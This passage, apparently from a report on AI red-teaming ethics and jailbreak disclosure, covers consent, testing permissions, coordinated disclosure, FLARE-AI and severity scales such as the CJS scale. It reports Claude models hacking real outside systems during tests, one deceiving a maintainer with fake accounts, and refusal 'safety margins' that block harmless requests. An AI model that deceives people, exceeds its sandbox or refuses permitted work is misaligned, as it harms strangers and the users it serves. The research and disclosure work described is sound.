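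The research team is also at risk. A ban can stop a project halfway through, and people who label thousands of harmful replies may find the work distressing. For this reason, USENIX asks authors to consider the wellbeing of team members.

#### Collecting prompts from forums

Copying posts can invade people's privacy even though it changes nothing on the forum. Under the US rules, private information covers behaviour in a setting where people reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. A Discord server that people join by invitation may be such a setting, though an open website clearly isn't. In Shen and colleagues' study, some users had apparently asked each other to keep a jailbreak off public sites, and they presumably didn't expect researchers to archive it.

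Some studies may need to collect data without consent because people who trade jailbreaks might leave or change their behaviour if asked for it. *The Menlo Report* acknowledges that studies of crime often need to go ahead without getting consent or even notifying people afterwards. That justification is weaker here, because writing a jailbreak isn't generally a crime and many people do it out of curiosity. A server's moderators could consent on behalf of its members, although members may not feel that moderators speak for them. Joining a closed group under a false identity would need a much stronger reason than reading an open one.

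Researchers can avoid much of the risk by storing less data. Shen and colleagues had to link posts by the same account to see how long people kept working on their jailbreaks, but a random code for each account would do this as well as a username. Releasing the prompts also raises privacy questions, because others can search for the exact words to try to find who wrote them.

#### Running an agent with internet access

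A scan's operator decides in advance what each probe contains, but an AI agent chooses its own actions, so the people running the test may not know whom it will affect.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and reported that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

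The maintainer was in much the same position as the Linux maintainers in 2021. In both cases, someone tried to get harmful code past a reviewer who hadn't agreed to a test. Here the deception came from the system under test rather than the researchers' plan, which may make the testers less blameworthy but made no difference to the maintainer. Under USENIX's standard, deceiving a person without consent can violate their rights even if nobody installs the code.

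Anthropic had similar problems in other tests. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases, but it judged the behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

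Researchers have good reason not to rely on warning a model that real people are involved. When the UK institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks didn't fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This was only one scenario, so such warnings may still work in others.

Security researchers who study live malware have a better approach. They run it on their own machines behind several layers of protection and assume that some of it may still escape. Researchers testing an agent can do the same by blocking all network access by default and allowing only copies of websites and software that they control. Before each run, someone should try to reach outside networks from inside the test environment, since a misconfiguration caused the four incidents at Anthropic. A person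 also has to watch the run and be able to stop it. The team needs a list of whom to call if something gets out, as *The Menlo Report* recommends for any study that could cause unintended harm.

If a study needs the open internet, the researchers can't identify everyone it might affect. They can still restrict the agent to reading pages, so that it can't submit forms, create accounts or upload files. But a request to read a page can sometimes change something on the server. Burnett and Feamster noted the same problem with the web requests in Encore.

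### Who reviews AI studies?

The Minnesota team went to a review board because peer reviewers raised questions about their paper. Much of the testing at AI companies never goes through peer review, because the results appear in the company's own reports or not at all. The US rules on human subjects cover federally funded research, so a privately funded test usually doesn't need an outside board's approval, even if it could affect strangers.

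One industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that companies usually have no ethics department to contact. In that researcher's case, a partner university had obtained ethics approval. Another interviewee thought universities were overly cautious and industry "dramatically under-cautious". These are two people's impressions. The large AI companies do have safety teams that decide how to run dangerous tests, but those teams work for the company whose product is being tested.

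NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist that includes questions about ethics and social impact, and its reviewers can refer a paper to ethics reviewers. Several of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees wanted security conferences to copy the checklist because it is more structured than an essay. But authors can easily complete a checklist without much thought, and it has the same timing problem, since an agent may have contacted strangers months before the authors fill it in.

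Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

When a test could reach strangers' systems, review can protect those strangers only if it happens before the test runs. Researchers have proposed registering study plans in advance, as medical researchers do, and sharing review boards between institutions. An AI company could adopt either proposal without waiting for a conference. The reviewers would mainly need to know which systems the agent can reach and who can stop it, and the company could tell them this without revealing how the model works.

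### Permission to test a hosted model

Unlike a public server, a hosted model comes with terms of use, and the provider can close the account of anyone who breaks them. The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 forbids users to bypass the company's safeguards to get harmful output, for example by jailbreaking, unless the company has authorised it. OpenAI's terms also forbid users to bypass its safety measures. An ordinary jailbreak study, done without the provider's permission, therefore breaks these terms.

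Conferences don't automatically reject a study for violating a service's terms. USENIX's 2025 ethics guidelines told authors to discuss in the paper why they had done so. For 2026, authors must still have weighed the risks and concluded that the violation was appropriate, but they may leave some or all of the details out of the paper. The organisers presumably knew that publishing a justification also means admitting the violation.

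#### What US law protects

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, for good-faith security research. Research qualifies if its only purpose is to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, if the researcher tries to avoid harm, and if the results are used mainly to make the type of device or service being tested safer. The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge.

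The policy gives researchers limited protection. It binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, and states and other countries can still prosecute. It also refers to security flaws. A jailbreak that yields working malware arguably reveals one, but a test of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women fits the definition poorly.

A copyright decision in October 2024 left a similar gap. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and one already covered security research. Researchers and security companies asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who found that the obstacles the applicants described came from companies'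 control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201.

The refusal suggests that copyright law wasn't the main obstacle to such research, so it was less of a defeat than it sounds. Even with the exemption, a company could still have closed a tester's account.

#### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), after finding that companies' terms and enforcement discouraged independent safety research. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce scenes from films.

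The proposal has a legal part and a technical part, because lawsuits and account bans need different remedies. Companies would commit not to sue over good-faith research that follows their rules for reporting flaws. They would also protect researchers' accounts. To do this, they could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies as a researcher, or give suspended users a transparent way to appeal.

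Many companies already make the legal promise for conventional security research, such as finding a way into their website. Protection for people who test a model's behaviour is less consistent, and companies often offer it through programmes they control. For example, OpenAI's 2025 programme for jailbreaks on biological topics chose its participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Longpre and colleagues argue that such programmes can't replace independent research, because the company chooses who takes part and may prefer people who are unlikely to embarrass it.

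#### Why providers restrict testing

Providers have good reasons to be careful. A researcher and a criminal can send the same prompt, and a general exemption for research would give criminals an excuse. A successful test produces a dangerous answer, whatever the tester intended. Providers also can't control whether a researcher stores that answer securely or publishes a jailbreak before it is fixed. Large tests take staff time, and a company that knowingly let someone obtain weapons instructions could face legal consequences if those instructions leaked.

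These reasons justify suspending an unknown account that asks for help with a nerve agent. They are weaker reasons for keeping it suspended once a university has confirmed who owns it and what the study is for. They hardly apply to tests for bias or bad medical advice, because a successful test there produces nothing dangerous. Providers could therefore match the checks to the possible harm. They could offer an appeal process for most research and require prior approval for the few subjects where a single answer could do serious damage.

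However, vetting can make measurements less reliable, because the provider can treat registered accounts differently from ordinary ones. Researchers who are allowed to test only from registered accounts can't check for this without breaking the terms. A safe harbour for measurement would need to cover some unregistered accounts. The researchers could give the account names to a university or another independent body before the study starts. The provider would learn the names when data collection ended, or earlier if it suspended one of the accounts.

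## Can a jailbreak be reported and fixed like a software flaw?

When a researcher finds a working jailbreak, publishing it at once would help people who want to misuse the model, but keeping quiet would leave the weakness in place for others to find. Security researchers had the same dilemma with software flaws and settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay.

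### How coordinated disclosure works

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. In outline, the process in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* runs as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw to the company that makes the software (the vendor), or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
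3. The vendor develops and tests a fix. Until it is ready, everyone involved keeps the details secret, which is called an embargo.
4. The finder, the vendor and the coordinator publish advisories, which describe the flaw and the remedy.
5. The people who run the software install the fix.

A coordinator is most useful when a flaw affects many vendors. In 2017, researchers who had found a weakness in WPA2, the standard that encrypts most Wi-Fi traffic, started by contacting at least six vendors. With help from the coordinator CERT/CC, that number grew to 84, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025). Coordination doesn't guarantee a fix, though. In a 2023 case involving software that protects internet routing, five vendors released fixes, two didn't, and one stopped supporting its product.

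An embargo with no end date would let a vendor ignore the report. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, therefore gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details if they don't. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos write that this deadline has become accepted practice.

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. Its *Reporting Transparency* page lists the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. One entry shows a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The trial was a response to slow supply chains, in which a chip maker may fix a flaw long before phone makers pass the fix on. Willis (2025) points out on the team's blog that a flaw is fixed for users only when they have installed the update.

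### Telling thousands of owners at once

Researchers who scan the internet often find machines that still have a flaw long after the vendor released a fix. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos use the term "notification" for writing to the owners of these machines, to distinguish it from disclosing a new flaw to a vendor. Three experiments tested whether notification works.

The first was part of the Heartbleed study. About two weeks after the flaw became public, a scan still found 588,686 vulnerable machines. The researchers excluded embedded devices, which made up 56% of these, because administrators probably had no way to patch many of them. They then randomly split the contacts for the remaining machines into two halves and emailed one half nine days before the other, so the second half served as a control group during those nine days.

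*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) compared different recipients and messages for reporting three kinds of security problem. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of reaching the owners of 44,790 vulnerable websites.

| | Heartbleed team | Li and colleagues | Stock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Heartbleed | Exposed industrial controls, gaps in IPv6 firewalls, servers that attackers can use to amplify floods of traffic | Known WordPress flaws, new flaws in individual websites |
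| Comparison | Contacts emailed early or late | Several kinds of notification and a control group | Four channels and a control group, all of equal size |
| Main effect | After eight days, 39.5% of notified contacts had begun patching, against 26.8% of the others | After two weeks, direct emails had roughly tripled the share of contacts acting on industrial controls and multiplied it by 2.4 for firewalls, with little effect on amplifiers | The best channel for WordPress flaws raised the share of fixed sites by about three percentage points |

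In the Heartbleed study, 57% of the emailed contacts had patched at least one of their machines, and the control group shows that many would have done so without an email. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos overstate this result by reporting it as 57% of vulnerable machines patched.

Li and colleagues found that detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. Reports sent through US-CERT, the US government's response team, had no detectable effect. Most operators who received the detailed emails still did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only some of their machines.

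For websites, the main obstacle was reaching anyone. Of the 35,832 reports in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, only 2,064 (5.8%) reached their recipients. When an owner read a report, the chance of a fix was about 40%. The reports may have caused fewer fixes than that figure suggests, since owners who read security emails are probably more careful than most.

The two 2016 studies disagree about reminders. Stock and colleagues found them helpful, but they sent reminders to all the groups they had notified. Li and colleagues sent a second email to a random half of the contacts who hadn't acted after a month, and it made no clear difference. Their design is better, but with only about 90 to 200 contacts per group, the study could have missed a small effect.

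A company that hosts its own AI model avoids this problem because it can change the model or its filters for every customer at once, but the earlier steps are harder with jailbreaks.

### Can anyone else confirm a jailbreak?

Nobody intended the Heartbleed bug, which let strangers read a server's memory, but a chatbot that explains how to find weaknesses in a program may be doing what its developer wants. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The policy may be only implicit, so a report can lead to disagreement about what the policy is.

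A detailed public policy makes such arguments easier to settle. Anthropic has published a list of what the cybersecurity filters on its Claude Fable 5 model should and shouldn't block. Writing ransomware is listed as prohibited, and fixing simple flaws in code is listed as benign. Getting the model to reveal its standing instructions doesn't count as a cyber jailbreak. But part of the list depends on what other models can do. The filters are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, so a reply that counts as a breach one year could be acceptable the next, once other models can easily find the same flaws.

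Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued early on that flaws in AI models differ enough from software flaws to need their own disclosure process. Organisers tried one at the DEF CON security conference. Participants received a document stating what a model was for, and submitted statistical evidence that it behaved otherwise. An independent panel settled disputes. The panel is a good solution because a company no longer decides alone whether its own model has failed.

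The same jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next because a model's replies are partly random. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten. An employee who tries it once will probably see a refusal and may close the report. The employee would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A report should state how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded.

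The report also has to identify the system precisely. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, interface and user's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems the paper surveyed ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security programme on the Bugcrowd platform, to 53, for MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longer forms help the recipient but discourage people from reporting.

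Finders also have trouble confirming a fix. If a jailbreak stops working on a hosted model, the finder can't tell whether the company acted on the report, changed something else, or blocked the finder's account. With ordinary software, anyone can install the old and new versions and compare them.

### Who needs to know when a jailbreak transfers?

Vendors with the same software flaw usually share code or a technical standard, as the Wi-Fi vendors did, so a coordinator can work out whom to contact. But jailbreaks can transfer between separately trained models, and the only way to know whether one does is to test it on each model. An outsider would have to send harmful requests to every company's model, generally in breach of its terms. It is simpler to describe the technique to each company and let it test its own models.

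Someone who finds a jailbreak currently has to 

contact each company separately in most cases. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

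Non-disclosure agreements can also be an obstacle, because they don't clearly allow a finder who has reported a jailbreak to one company to warn another (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Companies can share information themselves under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a warning to one company reaches the rest.

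### When is a jailbreak fixed?

A software patch usually fixes one identifiable flaw. The person who found the flaw can check the fix by rerunning the original attack and, ideally, inspecting the changed code. Rerunning a jailbreak prompt is much weaker evidence of a fix, because the developer may have blocked only that wording.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has said that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

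Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 partly support both sides. The average success rate of the jailbreaks they tested fell sharply between June and November 2023, so a developer can weaken a large set of attacks within months. But rewording the prompts partly restored their success rate, and the model seemed to be reacting to the jailbreak text rather than to the harmful request.

Google is probably right that a lasting solution takes time. Anthropic also expects that some jailbreaks will exploit a basic ability of the model and have no near-term fix. That is a reason to allow more time for fixes, but not a reason to refuse reports. Software vendors often publish a workaround, such as switching off a feature, while they prepare a patch. A filter that blocks most known versions of a jailbreak can serve the same purpose.

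To check such a filter, testers should test new versions of the attack instead of repeating the original prompt. Suppose they write 300 versions, of which 180 work before the fix and none work afterwards. They can then be 95% confident that the success rate for versions written in the same way is now below about 1%. That would be far better evidence than one failed prompt, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who studies the new filter. Some testers should therefore also spend a fixed number of hours trying to get the technique working again.

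A company can also stop a jailbreak by making its model refuse more requests overall. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless or low-risk requests that its filters block as a precaution, and says it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. That may be sensible, but it means some users are refused help with harmless requests. Anyone retesting a fix should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the attack and report how many the model now refuses.

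### What can be done about open-weight copies?

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version but can't make anyone download it. Even if researchers could reach everyone with a copy, the notification experiments suggest that the response would be limited. Most of the people contacted in the two 2016 studies took no action, although they were the likely victims of an attack. Someone who uses an open-weight model to write malware benefits from the jailbreak, so they have good reason to keep the old copy.

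An advisory can still help people who run open-weight models for others. A company that has built a customer-service chatbot on one doesn't want strangers to misuse it, and can switch to the new version or add a filter. Businesses that host open models for many customers are especially worth contacting, because a single change they make can protect many users.

For everyone else, the situation is like that of the embedded devices in the Heartbleed study, which had a known flaw but no practical way to get a patch. The developer can only plan for this before release, by assuming that users will eventually get past the model's safeguards. Telling the developer privately about a jailbreak can still help it improve the next model, but an embargo protects existing copies only until someone else finds the same technique.

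### Where can a finder report a jailbreak?

The table shows the main options. The descriptions of the companies' programmes come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay of 3 August 2026, and the programmes may have changed since.

| Channel | Accepts | Open to | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the company's consent |
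| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, but without payment | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Security programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws, with jailbreaks excluded | Not applicable to jailbreaks | Not applicable to jailbreaks |
| FLARE-AI | All AI flaws except those involving child sexual abuse material | Anyone | Up to the finder |

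Anthropic confirms on its own page that it takes reports of Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that finders don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell other affected companies. They suspect Anthropic is this open because of outside pressure, since it set up the programme after the US government reportedly prompted a suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber abilities. Still, the programme shows that an AI company can accept jailbreak reports without requiring finders to keep them secret permanently.

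The weapons programmes are much stricter. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's agreement, even after they are resolved. A company has good reason to keep weapons instructions and working prompts secret, but less reason to stop a finder from saying, after the fix, that a jailbreak existed and how long the repair took. In Longpre and colleagues' survey, the conventional security programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all allow some form of public disclosure, so the companies already accept it for other flaws.

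A finder without access to these programmes has few options. OpenAI has a general form for reporting content that breaks its rules. Google's products offer a "thumbs-down" button and a form for unlawful content, neither of which has room to explain a technique. SpaceXAI takes reports about its models by email. Barton-Cooper emailed the company in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing more can't know that and may conclude that publishing is the only way to get attention.

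#### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI describes a system of the same name that tries to replace the separate forms with one. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, it shows only the relevant questions, six of which are compulsory. It then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, suggests developers, coordinators and databases to send it to, and by default keeps no copy.

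Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI routes reports directly into CERT/CC's process. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* similarly says that users can send a report to the institute that houses CERT/CC, which can coordinate a fix among the affected vendors. When Zhu and colleagues released the system on 1 July 2026, they described it more cautiously, calling it a demo and writing that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it.

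FLARE-AI's design draws on feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had found, which led to clearer wording and "unknown" options. FLARE-AI can't make a company reply, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

### Would a clearing house help?

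FLARE-AI grew out of earlier proposals by Longpre and others, who wanted legal protection for good-faith research and disclosure rules that cover safety problems as well as security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would accept reports year-round and check who is submitting them. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all affected companies and relevant governments at the same time, and set an embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the companies supply, and release statistics on how quickly each company fixes its models.

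They also suggest changes that companies could make without waiting for a new institution. Non-disclosure agreements would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but finders could warn governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Bounty programmes, some of which now run for a month or two, would stay open all year. Both authors have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. They therefore know the problem in detail, but also have a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

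One objection is that a clearing house would create an information hazard, because a thief who broke in could get working jailbreaks for every major model. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a clearing house that grades jailbreaks and shares data for training filters would have to store some. It could leave the harmful outputs out of the shared data, because examples of the attacks are often more useful for training filters. It would also have to decide which small companies and open-weight developers may see the reports, weighing protection for their users against the risk of giving more people access to the attacks.

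Liability is another obstacle. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. A dated report from an independent body would be such a record, which would make a warning harder to ignore but might also make companies reluctant to join. There is little direct evidence of how much fear of liability matters in practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from AI, and later withdrew its support. This suggests that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

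The number of reports may be the most immediate problem. AI models have become good at finding software flaws. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted about 1,500 serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), which catalogues software flaws, described a growing workload at every stage from checking reports to fixing the flaws.

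Jailbreaks could produce a similar flood of reports. Gleave's research found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Treating each combination as a separate flaw would overwhelm a clearing house and exaggerate the number of real weaknesses. The clearing house would do better to group reports by technique, as MLCommons's classification groups attacks, and handle each group as one case. That would also fit the way companies have to test their fixes.

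### A disclosure process for jailbreaks

Jailbreaks can be reported privately in much the same way as software flaws, provided the report includes the policy the output violated, the exact system tested and the success rate over a stated number of attempts. Confirming a jailbreak requires repeated trials and, when the finder and the company disagree, an outside judge.

The 90-day deadline is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Project Zero's threat to publish works because the details of most software flaws also help defenders protect themselves. The public can't defend itself against someone else's chemical weapon, so publishing a jailbreak that gets a model to help make one could do more harm than the company's delay. A finder could still follow the milder part of Project Zero's policy and announce within a week that a report exists, which company received it and when the deadline expires. Such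 an announcement would have made SpaceXAI's silence visible without revealing anything about the technique. At the deadline, the finder or a clearing house could publish the general type of attack and the success rates before and after any fix, with more detail for less dangerous subjects.

The advisory also has to name the model snapshot that the testers checked, because the next one may behave differently. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, two types of attack worked more often on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5. Software companies keep a test for every flaw they have fixed and run it on each new release to catch any that return. AI companies can do the same with jailbreaks, as long as someone keeps writing new versions of the old attacks.

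## How should the severity of a jailbreak be scored?

A company with hundreds of jailbreak reports needs to know which to handle first, and a government that hears about a jailbreak needs to know whether to act. Security teams have long sorted software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates them from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks had no accepted equivalent in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was and a leading model went offline for more than two weeks.

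### What CVSS measures

To score a flaw, a rater answers a fixed list of multiple-choice questions. In version 3.1, some questions are about how difficult the attack is, such as whether it works over the internet and whether the attacker needs an account. Others are about the damage, such as whether the attacker can read or change data. Each answer has a set number, and a formula combines the numbers. For Heartbleed, the first group contributes 3.9 points and the second 3.6, for a total of 7.5, or "high".

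Version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in use when Heartbleed became public in 2014, rated the bug 5.0, or "medium". The formula treated the damage as limited because an attacker could read only part of a server's memory and couldn't change anything, even though that part could include secret keys.

Raters also disagree with one another and with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some CVSS questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings.

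CVSS scores also poorly predict which flaws attackers will use. In 2014, Allodi and Massacci compared the scores with records of real attacks and concluded that fixing a flaw because of its high score was no better than choosing at random. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's review of these systems, repeats that conclusion. CVSS was designed to measure severity, not the chance of an attack, but many organisations, including US federal agencies, used it to set deadlines for fixes.

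### How EPSS predicts exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on past flaws to predict whether security companies' sensors will record an attempt to exploit a flaw. The model uses over 1,400 features, such as the product affected and whether attack code is public. Anyone with the sensor data can check the predictions, because about one in ten flaws with a score of 10% should come under attack within 30 days.

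FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains both systems, compared them on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of these (2.8%) over 30 days.

| Rule for choosing what to fix | Flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers used | Share of all attacked flaws included |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 4.0% | 82% |
| EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |

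Choosing flaws by their high CVSS scores was therefore slightly better than choosing at random, but EPSS found most of the attacked flaws with less than a twentieth of the work. However, the sensors EPSS relies on miss attacks they can't recognise, and a probability of attack doesn't indicate how much damage would follow. Resilient Cyber recommends combining several measures, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency has replaced its CVSS-based rules for federal agencies with a decision framework called SSVC.

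### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on a call with White House officials about something else, then spoke to the treasury secretary.

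The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without approval. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the results Anthropic had reviewed as a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic names could do the same, including the much weaker Claude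 Haiku 4.5.

Officials described the jailbreak very differently. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) didn't consider other models national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

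Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. Its cloud division, AWS, later wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that the latest version of Fable's safeguards left adversaries without "significant new security capabilities". By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique, so the statement isn't evidence about the original safeguards.

The most detailed outside account supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of vulnerability disclosure, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concludes that the report showed routine defensive work. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts had signed an open letter against the order. But by Moussouris's account, the colleagues who agreed with her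 hadn't read the report, so their signatures don't independently confirm her reading.

#### What the comparison with weaker models can show

If weaker models can do everything in the report, the report doesn't demonstrate a new danger. But a test that every model passes can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with known flaws and code they had planted flaws in. If the flaws were easy to find, a bypass that unlocked all of Mythos 5's abilities would have produced much the same results as one that unlocked almost none.

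A harder test could have shown whether Anthropic or the officials were right about the jailbreak. Suppose Mythos 5 finds 60% of a set of difficult flaws and the best widely available model finds 5%. If Fable 5 with the bypass also finds about 5%, Anthropic is right, and if it finds nearly 60%, the officials are. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes used the tasks in Amazon's report, and it gives no success rates or numbers of attempts.

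Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company also says the new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but flags more harmless coding requests. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but in its post Anthropic attributes only the general assessment to CAISI.

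### Anthropic's severity scale

During the suspension, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the two sides were developing a way to assess such flaws, which would also guide government intervention. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

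- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score requires expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that an expert has to sort through for the few useful results scores lower.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
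- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder is keeping secret gets zero.

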